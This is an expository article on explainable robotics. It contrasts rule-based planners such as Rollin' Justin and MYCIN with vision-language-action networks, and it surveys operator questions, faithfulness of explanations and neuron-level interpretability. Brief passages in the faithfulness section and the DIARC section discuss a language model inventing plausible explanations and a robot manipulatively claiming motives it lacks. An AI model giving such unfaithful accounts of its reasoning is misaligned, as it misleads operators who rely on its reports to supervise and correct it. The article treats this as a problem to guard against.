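# Making robot reasoning understandable to human operators: explicit rules, neural networks and the translation between them

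## What a robot holds inside and what its operator needs to know

Explainable robotics studies how robots can give people a correct, understandable account of what they do and why. This account matters most to the operator, who supervises the robot while it works and can correct or stop it. Some robots decide by applying explicit rules and plans that engineers wrote. Others use a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Many combine the two, and the mix affects how much an operator can learn by inspecting the robot's internal workings.

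### One moment in two forms

An operator tells a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. The arm grips the bowl, lifts it and moves towards the plate. It stops halfway, and the operator asks why.

Apart from the stop, the task comes from an experiment. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, ran a network called OpenVLA on simulated jobs of this kind and saved, at every time step, a description of the scene together with the network's internal values. With the bowl in the air, the description amounts to this:

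```
grasped(bowl)               true
on(bowl, plate)             false
on-table(bowl)              false
should-move-towards(plate)  true
```

Each line is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of named objects. The full description has 224 predicates about objects and 12 about what the arm is doing. In this experiment the simulator supplied them, but a robot that reasons with rules would hold such a list itself.

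Inside OpenVLA, one layer of the network represents the same moment as a list of 4,096 numbers, such as 0.21, −1.07 and 0.58 (made-up values). Researchers call the list that a layer computes for a given input an activation. Lu and colleagues read one from each of 33 layers, or 135,168 numbers per time step. None of the numbers has a label, and on the standard view a network spreads each concept over many of them (a distributed representation).

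An internal representation is anything inside a robot that stands for the world, the robot's goals or its next action. For moving an arm, a neural network's numerical activations work better than symbolic predicates. The network computes the next movement from its activations, while the predicates leave out the tilt of the bowl and the speed of the arm. The robot's state therefore contains all the information needed for control, but the operator needs it in a different form. It has no terms for bowls or plates, and it consists of thousands of values where the operator wants one fact. It also does not separate out causes. An operator who asks "Why did you stop?" wants to know what made the difference between stopping and carrying on, and a list of values that jointly produce a movement does not identify that.

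Predicates describe the robot's state in words and at a level of detail that the operator can use, but they don't by themselves explain why it stopped. In the listing above, the gripper has the bowl and the plate is the next target, which only makes the stop more puzzling. An explanation also needs a rule, which is an explicit if-then statement over predicates that the robot applies when it decides. The rule "If something blocks the path to the target, stop", together with the predicate that triggered it, would explain the stop.

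The engineering standard described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinctions and adds honesty. It defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Honesty is the hardest of these conditions for an operator to check from outside.

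*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places representations on a spectrum according to how well people and systems can exchange information through them. The spectrum starts with latent representations, such as activations. Weakly structured representations, such as attention patterns or groups of neurons, have some organisation but no defined meaning. Mixed representations include graphs, causal models and natural language, which has a grammar but also conveys intentions and emotions. Structured symbols, such as logic programs and annotated code, come next. The spectrum ends with purely symbolic representations, which have unambiguous meanings that people often have to specify by hand.

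Communication between a user and a machine can be easier in one direction than the other. A user can give new game rules to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, but cannot learn from it why a particular move is promising. The spectrum from latent representations to words or symbols is qualitative, with no measure of where a given robot falls on it. It still helps define a translation layer, which is any component that moves a robot's internal representation from the latent end towards words or symbols that a person understands.

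### The layers of a robot

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the classical robot as separate components with explicit interfaces. In the bowl task, perception turns camera images into the positions of the bowl and plate. Task planning then chooses the actions, which are to grasp the bowl, carry it over the plate and release it. A plan is an ordered list of such actions that states the preconditions and effects of each. Motion planning finds a path along which the arm hits nothing, and control drives the motors and corrects small errors as they arise.

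A halt can start in any of these layers. Perception may lose the plate, a precondition may fail, no clear path may exist, or a motor may meet more resistance than it should. The operator sees the same motionless arm each time and asks much the same question, so the wording doesn't show which fault caused the halt. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) pairs sample questions with faults in a kitchen robot. It matches "Why didn't you pick the jello box?" with an object out of reach, and "Why didn't you pick the peeler?" with an object that nobody had configured.

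In 2026, the layers that engineers write by hand vary from robot to robot. Perception is the most widely learned layer. Even *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), which calls for explicit logic to make every major decision, leaves vision to neural networks. Task planning in factories is still largely hand-written. According to *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), classical systems keep their process logic in finite-state machines (charts of named stages with conditions for moving between them) or behaviour trees (branching structures of actions and checks). Many industrial robots simply repeat motion sequences that experts designed and programmed, according to Fraunhofer IPT's *AI-Powered Robotics in Industrial Production*.

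Many recent systems combine conventional and learned components. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) keeps a hand-written state machine and pre-taught motions, and uses learned controllers for the steps where parts vary in position or shape. *TiPToP* (2026) uses learned models to turn a camera image and an instruction into a scene description with a symbolic goal, which it passes to a conventional planner and controller. The reason for combining them is practical. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) found a fully classical pipeline "functional but fragile" because it was sensitive to lighting and to errors in estimating where objects lay, and needed a lot of tuning at every stage.

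Other robots use learned components at nearly every level of control. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system for humanoid robots with three layers, all of them neural networks. The top layer interprets scenes and language and sequences behaviours. The middle one sets joint targets 200 times a second. The lowest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Despite this division into layers, the operator still has no readable plan, because the top layer's output to the middle one is another list of numbers.

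Hand-written code tends to remain in robots as a limit on what the learned parts can do. An interviewee of DirectIndustry (2026) recommends a certified, deterministic safety layer, so that the AI "never has final authority over hazardous motion". If such a layer stopped the arm in the bowl scene, the reason is in a few lines of safety code, and an operator who searched the network's activations would not find it.

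### What a vision-language-action model is

A robot's policy maps what it senses to what it does, whether people wrote the policy or a machine learned it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on recorded robot actions.

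*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains the working cycle using RT-2, the 2023 Google model that introduced the term. RT-2 received a written request and a camera image, and returned a row of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The robot interpreted these as a target position for its gripper, three angles of rotation and a degree of opening. It moved a few inches, took a new picture and queried the model again, sometimes dozens of times for one task. In one test, the robot moved a cola can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in its robot training data. The model had learned the connection from web data. No programmer had written a rule about her, so an operator could not look one up afterwards.

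Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the general form as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's sense of its own joints. The output $A_t$ is a short run of future actions, which the field calls a chunk. Some VLAs do all this in one network. Others pair a slow network that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the arm, and the two communicate in numbers. Hierarchical VLAs put a readable step in between:

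$$\text{images so far},\ \ell_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{high-level model}}\; z_t, \qquad z_t,\ I_t,\ q_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{low-level model}}\; A_t$$

The high-level model takes the images so far and produces $z_t$, which may be a sentence such as "move the bowl over the plate" or a path drawn on the image. The low-level model turns $z_t$ into movement. An operator can read $z_t$, so this design shows the operator more than the other two do.

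These models have begun to reach production lines. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its most capable VLA so far (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*) reported that two models sorted car parts with 96% success in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz lines. One model tracked the workflow while the new VLA moved a humanoid's arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts.

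### What operators ask

The questions people put to robots fall into a few kinds, and each calls for something different from the machine.

| Question | In the bowl scene | What the robot needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Are you still holding the bowl? | Its current action and the state of the objects |
| Why? | Why did you stop? | The condition that triggered the stop |
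| Why not something else? | Why didn't you go round the cup? | The alternatives, and what ruled them out |
| What next? | Will you put the bowl back? | The rest of the plan |
| Will it work? | What if the bowl slips? | A forecast, and its response to failure |

A robot with an explicit plan can tell its operator what it will do next by listing the remaining steps, but a single-network VLA has only the current chunk of movements to consult.

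Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, measured how often people ask each kind of question. They showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Of these, 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done, 9.8% were why-questions, and 6.1% were about possible problems. But participants rated the questions about possible problems as more important than the why-questions, with averages of 4.01 and 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. The why-questions had the second-lowest average of twelve categories. An older survey, *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), had called why-questions probably the most difficult and the most important of all.

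The low rating should not count for much in the bowl scene, because Wachowiak and colleagues' participants were members of the public who mostly saw robots succeed. People typically need an explanation when a robot's plan departs from what they expected, according to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), and an arm that halts with a bowl in the air is such a departure. The same review notes that people's questions about plans are contrastive, meaning "why this instead of that?" Only 28% of the why-questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' collection stated the alternative, so a robot would often have to infer it. "Why did you stop?" could mean "instead of continuing" or "instead of putting the bowl down first", and these have different answers.

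Some questions also concern a single decision, while others concern how the robot decides in general. Luckcuck and colleagues give an example of each from a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. Its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B. A safety inspector asks why it can't go to a point too close to a waste drum, and wants to know that it would reject that destination every time. Even a question about a single event can have several good answers. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) describes office robots whose accounts of a trip vary in abstraction, specificity and how much of the route they cover.

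### Operators, engineers and investigators

When a robot arm stops, its operator has to decide quickly whether to let it continue, correct it or shut it down. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can delay such a decision at a critical moment. An explanation like "The cup is in the way" is about the right length. An engineer repairing the robot needs to know which component produced the fault and under what conditions it will recur. The engineer may therefore also want camera frames, the planner's failed paths and the activations.

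Accident investigators depend on what the robot recorded at the time. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe sets out levels of transparency for them, each of which includes the ones below it. At the first level, the robot must carry a device that records the surrounding situation. The next three levels require time-stamped logs of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs; then of high-level decisions; and then of the reasons for those decisions. At the top level, the designers must also supply tools to visualise the log. For ordinary users, the levels run from a manual, through an interactive simulation, to functions that answer "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?".

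A rule-based robot can log the reason for a decision by storing the rule that fired. A learned model such as a VLA can store every activation, but an investigator still could not tell from that complete record why the robot acted. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a cruder version of this problem in early driverless cars, whose recorders showed what went wrong but not why.

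### Inspectable, understandable, faithful, useful

Much confusion in this field comes from treating these four words as synonyms. A representation is inspectable if someone can open it and see its contents, and understandable if a person can tell what the contents mean. The 4,096 numbers are inspectable but not understandable. Winfield and colleagues raise the open question of whether a network is transparent if people can examine every part of it and still not understand its behaviour as a whole.

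An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the action. If a robot reports that a cup blocked its way, but its arm stopped because it had lost track of the plate, the explanation is easy to understand but false. One test is to remove the cup and see whether the arm still stops. A readable plan can also misstate what caused the action. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the low-level part of a hierarchical VLA usually receives the images and the instruction as well as the plan, so nothing in ordinary training forces it to act on the plan. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up an answer. People can easily miss such errors because, according to *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, they tend to assume that robots do not lie.

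An explanation is useful if it helps the operator do the job better, for instance by improving their mental model, the picture of how the robot works that they use to predict what it will do. "Force on joint four exceeded its limit" may be entirely faithful but not help an operator who doesn't know what joint four does. Explanations can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

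Researchers disagree about which of these properties to secure first, and how. Some, including Luckcuck and colleagues, would build the robot's reasoner from explicit knowledge, so that the explanation comes from the same rules and beliefs that produced the action. Others would let the robot learn, because learned policies handle situations that nobody wrote rules for, and would develop tools to read the network directly. A third group keeps the learned policy and adds a translation layer that gives the operator predicates, rules or sentences, as Lu and colleagues did with OpenVLA. Sceptics doubt that explanations of any kind make operators much better at supervising robots, and would rather work on testing, hard limits on movement and a reliable way to stop the machine.

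## The case for reasoning in explicit rules and plans

Some roboticists think a robot should reason with explicit knowledge from the start, because they consider such a robot easier to explain than a trained network. *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics* (Stulp, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) names the two kinds of explanation involved. A trained network holds its knowledge only implicitly, so an outside observer has to draw it out afterwards, much as a psychoanalyst does with a patient's unconscious. The paper calls this Freudian explanation. A robot that reasons with symbols already holds its knowledge explicitly, so explaining it means translating those symbols into natural language, which also consists of symbols. The paper calls this Wittgensteinian explanation, after a remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* that definitions are rules for translating one language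 into another.

Stulp and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) don't object to neural networks as such, and are content for a robot to use deep learning to recognise a spoon. But people already know what a spoon is for and can state it, so the researchers want engineers to write it down: "What is known (by humans), should not be learned (by robots)." Freudian methods may still be necessary for the learned parts, but engineers should prefer Wittgensteinian ones wherever they have the choice.

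On this view, much hand-written software is also at fault. In the slides for their talk, Stulp, Bauer and colleagues (*Explainability in Robotics*) complain that developers often fail to share their explicit knowledge of a task with the robot. For example, an engineer might program the exact joint movements that carry a bowl to a plate without representing the plate as the bowl's destination. The robot could not then answer a question about the purpose of those movements.

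### The Green Button Challenge

Robots have a red button that stops them in an emergency. Stulp asked his department to add a green one. Pressing it once should make the robot say aloud what it is doing, in language a non-expert can follow, and pressing it again should make the robot explain why. Five teams had a week to do this. According to Stulp's blog post *What?* (2020), some robots' programs already represented what the robot was doing fairly well, so the team only had to add speech. Programs that specified how to move, but not what the movement was or what it was for, took more work. One robot talked almost constantly about one of its joints, so explicit knowledge does not guarantee a relevant answer.

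The winning team worked on Rollin' Justin, a humanoid on a mobile base. Justin stores each action as a template with a symbolic header, which lists the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, and a geometric body, which turns the action into movements. A general-purpose planning program chains the headers into a plan that reaches the goal, and explanations use only the headers.

To answer "what?", Justin reports the name of the current action. To answer "why?", it needs a reason for the action's place in the plan. Write the plan as $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the set of goal facts as $G$. An action $a_j$ belongs in the plan if at least one of its effects, $p$, meets one of two conditions:

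$$p \in \mathrm{pre}(a_l)\ \text{ for some } l \text{ with } j < l \le n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \in G$$

Either a later action needs the fact that $a_j$ brings about, or that fact is part of the goal.

The team tried this on a mock Martian solar farm, built for experiments with astronauts on the International Space Station. Justin had to clean a solar panel, which was locked in position at the start.

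| Step | Action | Effect | What needs the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlock the panel | Panel unlocked | Step 2 |
| 2 | Rotate the panel | Panel in cleaning position | Step 5 |
| 3 | Lock the panel | Panel locked | Step 5 |
| 4 | Grasp the wiper | Wiper in hand | Step 5 |
| 5 | Clean the panel | Panel clean | The goal |

Matching effects to preconditions can produce false links, because a later action may undo a fact and another may restore it. Cleaning requires a locked panel, and the panel was locked before Justin began, but step 1 unlocked it and step 3 locked it again. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the goal, starting with the latest action that makes the panel clean, which is step 5. It then searches back from each precondition of step 5, so that "panel locked" leads to step 3, "panel in cleaning position" to step 2 and "wiper in hand" to step 4. Rotation needs an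 unlocked panel, which leads to step 1. Unlocking needs a locked panel, and since no earlier action produced one, the algorithm treats this fact as true from the start and adds no link. Each precondition gets at most one link, while one effect may satisfy preconditions of several later actions.

If someone presses the button while Justin is rotating the panel, Justin replies that it is executing the rotation. If the person keeps pressing, Justin says that it wants the panel rotated, then that it wants to carry out the cleaning, and then that it wants the panel to be clean. At the next press, it says, "I don't know. Nobody told me."

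When an action has several effects, Justin follows the one listed first, because the team usually regards that as the main effect. It could instead follow the link that reaches furthest ahead, which would give fewer, bigger steps. Either way, if the plan contains no superfluous actions, each answer leads to a later point in the plan, so the chain must end at the goal. Stulp and colleagues state this condition in their slides.

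Justin's last reply is accurate. A person gave it the goal, and its knowledge contains no reason for wanting a clean panel. A language model in the same position could easily have offered a plausible reason, such as dust reducing the power supply, whether or not anyone had that reason in mind.

The links show what the rotation contributes to the plan, but not why the planner chose this plan over another. An operator couldn't use the graph to find out why Justin turned the panel with its right arm, because the graph doesn't record the options that the planner passed over. The challenge was also a proof of concept in an environment that the planner treated as fully predictable, and Stulp and colleagues did not measure whether the answers helped anyone.

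### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

The same pattern is decades older than Justin. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge as rules) to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. Its explanation feature grew out of debugging. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's retrospective chapter, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule in use as program code. The team realized that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

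MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify it and checked whether their conditions held. It checked some conditions by applying further rules and others by asking the doctor. Each question therefore came from a rule, which the doctor could display with the WHY command.

In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and shows rule 37, separating the conditions it has already established from the one it still has to check. It has established that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there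 is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN replies that the category will help determine the organism's identity through rule 3.

HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its grounds. When a user asked how MYCIN had determined the organism's use of oxygen, the program cited rule 27. For the result of the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered. An operator who could trace a robot's belief to its source in this way would learn whether to doubt a rule, a sensor or their own earlier instruction.

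A doctor could also control the size of the steps. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, scored the information in a rule as $-\log(\mathrm{CF})$, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. This number expresses how strongly the rule's conditions support its conclusion. A rule that is true by definition has a CF of 1 and scores zero. The command WHY 3 covered about a third of the total distance to the top goal, measured in these scores. Davis and colleagues admitted that the formula had no formal justification and that a better measure would account for what the doctor already knew.

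MYCIN could also explain why it had not done some things. When a user asked why it hadn't considered streptococcus, it named a rule that could have led to that conclusion and reported that the rule did not apply because the organism did not have the round shape of a coccus.

### "Why not?", failures and norms

Robots need a fuller version of that answer, because their actions change the world and later actions depend on the result. Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, gave a Baxter robot arranging objects on a table a logic program, which is a set of facts and rules from which a solver computes both beliefs and plans. One of its rules reads:

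```
impossible pickup(robot, A)  if  below(A, B)
```

The robot cannot pick up an object that has another on top of it. Suppose it picks up a blue block, puts it aside and then picks up an orange one. To justify picking up the blue block, it looks for a condition that would have blocked a later action before this step but not after it. It finds that the blue block was on top of the orange one. To answer a "why not" question, it looks for rules that forbid the action and checks which of their conditions held. Asked why it had not put a block on a tennis ball, it replied, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface." The operator in the bowl scene could get the same kind of answer to "Why didn't you go round the cup?" if the robot had a rule about how much room the arm needs.

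Mota and Sridharan measured how much that proviso matters. They had Baxter make 100 plans for real arrangements of objects and answer 400 questions, with and without some rules that it had learned from experience. Its answers to "why" questions included 94% of the facts in the reference answers when it had the learned rules, and 65% when it did not. For "why not" questions, the share fell from 100% to about 69% without the rules, although every fact that the robot cited was correct. Nothing in a correct but incomplete answer shows the operator that a reason is missing.

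The program also treats uncertain observations as certain once their probability is high enough. Baxter misjudged spatial relations about 15% of the time, so a statement such as "I observed the green can on the white block" is only as reliable as the robot's vision.

How much detail an explanation gives is a separate choice. *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2019) describes a simulated robot that can vary the detail in three ways. Abstraction sets the units of the description, such as rooms or small cells within rooms, and cups or their handles. Specificity sets how many considerations the robot mentions. It may say only that it took the longer corridor because the shorter one was crowded, or it may add its battery level and its ability to move safely. Verbosity sets how much of the plan the explanation covers, from the last action alone to every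 action with its preconditions and effects. Veloso's office robots had varied their accounts in similar ways, but Sridharan and Meadows consider the methods they used too closely tied to the task of crossing a building.

A belief-and-goal agent stores its beliefs, its goals, and scripts of actions for achieving those goals. DIARC, a robot control system developed at Tufts University, belongs to the wider class of cognitive architectures, which combine such beliefs and scripts with perception, language and action. In *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues used DIARC to explain failures. When someone gives a command, the robot checks whether it has a script for the action, whether the person has the authority to order it, and whether the script's starting conditions hold. It then acts and watches for errors, and its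 explanation of a failure depends on which check failed.

Thielstrom and colleagues showed 100 people videos of a robot that could not complete the order "prepare the product", and asked them to pick the right remedy from five. Some heard only which action had failed, as in "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product." They chose the right remedy less often than people who heard a reason, such as "the scale is occupied". Longer explanations that spelled out how the goal, the action and the reason fitted together did not significantly improve accuracy further. The researchers had staged the videos and edited the explanations in, so the experiment tested the wording more than the robot. Such a robot has the least to report when an error occurs during movement. If its arm halts in mid-air, for example, it may well have no information beyond the fact that a motor didn't respond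 as expected.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, extended DIARC to social rules. They want an explanation to describe how the robot actually reached its decision, and they call it manipulative for a robot to say "I'm just trying to help" if no representation of helping guided its behaviour. Their example is a simulated shopping robot that should leave the shop with as many items as possible but must not steal. They write the ban on stealing as

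$$\forall x\; G\,\neg\big(\text{holding}(x) \land \neg\,\text{bought}(x) \land \text{leftStore}\big)$$

where $G$ means "now and at every later time". For every object, it must never be the case that the robot has left the shop holding it without having bought it. This rule has strict priority over collecting items.

The shop sells glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford only one of them. It buys the glasses and leaves. When a person asks why it didn't leave with both, the program checks that the robot did leave one behind, and then whether it could have taken both. It could have, so the program works out the least bad way of doing so and compares the rules that would have broken with the rules the robot's actual choice broke. The robot replies that taking both items "would have broken more important rules". If the person asks further, it describes the theft this would have involved.

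This method compares the robot's choice with the alternative the person has in mind, which Justin's graph cannot do. But it assumes that the robot can observe the whole state of the world and predict the result of every action with certainty. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot could not rely on either assumption.

### Explicit plans in 2025 and 2026

Explicit plans remain a standard basis for robot explanations. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review from October 2026, uses a robot's goal to answer "what?", its plan to answer "how?", and its current knowledge of the situation to answer "why?". A robot can answer "how?" and "why?" from a chain of actions linked by preconditions. Counterfactual questions require more, because the robot has to work out what change in the situation would have changed the result.

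*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) tested which parts of a plan a robot should mention first. Participants played an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. After each statement, they guessed which of three goals the robot was pursuing. When it led with its most informative actions, people guessed correctly 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, the robot had to describe half the plan when it worked backwards from the last action, and nearly all of it when it started from the beginning. Many plans start with similar steps, so describing a plan in order can be a slow way to convey its goal.

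Some new systems build explicit plans for reasons unrelated to explanation. TiPToP, for example, combines learned vision with a conventional planner, and its plans are broadly the kind that Justin's backward pass needs. An engineer could add explanations like Justin's without changing the learned vision, but these explanations would rely on its description of the scene without checking it.

### Why rules should be easier to inspect

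The general argument has five premises, and the bowl scene can illustrate all of them. Suppose the arm stopped because of these two lines:

```
stop            if  carrying(X), target(Y), blocked(Y)
blocked(Y)      if  distance(obstacle, path-to(Y)) < 10 cm
```

The first argument for explicit rules is that their terms refer to things the operator can point at, such as a bowl, a plate or an obstacle. Davis and colleagues made the same point about MYCIN, whose rules used common medical concepts, so each rule was comprehensible by itself. Names alone don't distinguish rules much from neural networks, because a translation layer could also attach names to a network's activations.

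The next premise is that rules have local effect. Each rule lists all of its own conditions, so a reader can tell when it will apply without studying the rest of the program. In a network with a distributed representation, the effect of one number depends on many others. This independence makes rules longer, and Davis and colleagues found that a rule became unwieldy with more than about six conditions. Local effect also weakens as a program grows, since another rule may take priority over the one being read.

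Rules and plans also record what each decision depended on. An operator can trace the stop back to `blocked(plate)`, then to a measured distance, and then to the cup. Arnold and colleagues explain the value of this with an old example from philosophy. One can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not make the pole that height. Similarly, an observer who notices that the arm tends to stop near cups can use that pattern to predict stops, but the pattern doesn't identify their cause. The recorded links identify the condition that the robot used.

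The strongest point in favor of explicit rules and plans is that the same structure can produce both the decision and the explanation. MYCIN ran its rules as program code and translated the same code into English for the doctor. If the bowl robot prints the line that fired, the explanation cannot cite a rule that the robot doesn't have. This gives the explicit approach an advantage in faithfulness, because a separate explainer's account must be shown to match what happened inside the robot. Even MYCIN had this advantage only in part. Scott and colleagues report that its explanation routines could read the rules but not the interpreter that decided which rules to try. Programmers had built their own understanding of the interpreter into those routines, so a later change to the interpreter could have made the explanations wrong without anyone noticing.

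The last premise is that explicit rules are easier to repair. If the arm stops for a cup that is safely out of the way, an engineer can change 10 cm to 5 cm, and anyone can read what changed. Davis and colleagues could add a rule to MYCIN without having to change other rules so that the program would use it. A person can change the rules of Arnold and colleagues' shopping robot without opening the program, by telling it "You must not leave the store" to add a rule and "You may leave the store" to remove it. Developers of a learned policy would typically have to retrain it on new examples and then check that its other behaviour had not changed. Editing a rule is easy to do and to check only if the effect is local, so this premise depends on the earlier one.

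The argument applies only to what someone has put into symbols. In the bowl scene, the distance to the obstacle probably comes from a neural network that processes camera images. If that network mistakes a shadow for a cup, the robot will report that an obstacle blocked its path, which matches its reasoning, but the operator will see an empty table. An engineer could use the rules to trace the error to the camera system, but would need the methods that Stulp and colleagues call Freudian to find out why the network detected a cup.

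## The case for learned networks, and for reading them directly

Engineers can't write rules for what they can't put into words, and that includes much of a robot arm's work. Anyone can shut the lid of a toolbox, but few people could say how hard they press, or how their hand changes course when the hinge sticks. Hand-written rules fail at this kind of contact because the forces depend on friction and stiffness that engineers rarely know in advance. They fail at vision because no one has managed to define a cup in terms of pixel values. Both problems get worse as the objects vary, since each new lid or cup may need new rules. Stulp and colleagues want engineers to write down whatever humans already know, but people can't write down much of what they know about moving their hands.

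Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 gives an idea of how far learned control now goes with such jobs. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed the lid of a black toolbox in 93% of attempts, which the baseline model never managed. Success at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and at brushing rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. 凤凰网 reported that the tests covered more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. These figures compare one network with another, so they don't prove that a hand-written program would have failed, although it is hard to imagine writing explicit rules for tying a bow.

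Sweeping still fails about half the time, and an operator who watches it fail will want to know why. Supporters of learned control argue that a network is easier to inspect than a brain. An experimenter can record every number inside it, change any of them during a run, and watch what the robot does next.

### Three concepts in two numbers

An engineer can point to `blocked(plate)` in the bowl robot's rule listing, but a network has no such line. A very small example shows why.

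Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to hold three concepts: the gripper has the bowl, the plate is ahead, and a cup is in the way. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$v_{\text{bowl}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_{\text{plate}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_{\text{cup}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network stores a scene by adding up the vectors of the concepts that hold in it. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of the stored activation with that concept's vector. The result should be 1 if the concept holds and 0 if it doesn't.

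| What holds in the scene | Activation | Bowl reading | Plate reading | Cup reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bowl and plate | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bowl, plate and cup | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bowl and the plate are both active, the bowl reading is 0.5 instead of 1, and the reading for the absent cup is −1 instead of 0. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an empty scene.

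This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time. The network can also discard negative readings, which makes the first row of the table exactly right and leaves the second with only one error, that it is too faint. Real layers are also much larger. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically have a dot product with a magnitude of only about 0.016, so the layer can hold many more concepts than it has numbers with little interference. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It is an extreme kind of distributed representation, because each number also helps represent several concepts.

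Neither number in the toy network means anything alone. The first goes up when the gripper has the bowl, but goes down when a plate or a cup appears. An engineer who added 1 to it to strengthen "bowl" would also lower the plate and cup readings by 0.5 each. Changing 10 cm to 5 cm in the rule program had no such side effect. The toy network represents the concept of a cup in the way as a direction across both numbers, and an engineer has to find that direction before using it.

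### The dispute about single neurons

Researchers kept finding neurons, the individual hidden units of a network, that respond to unrelated things, and superposition became the standard explanation. The best-known example, from the AI company Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Much of the field stopped studying neurons one at a time, because doing so seemed hopeless if neurons mix unrelated things.

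In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description of its workings as the learned dictionaries that had replaced them. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread its classic evidence. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer made sense to the people who first studied it, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

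In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain why some neurons appear to respond to unrelated concepts. Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap also studied what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama language model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. Among the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

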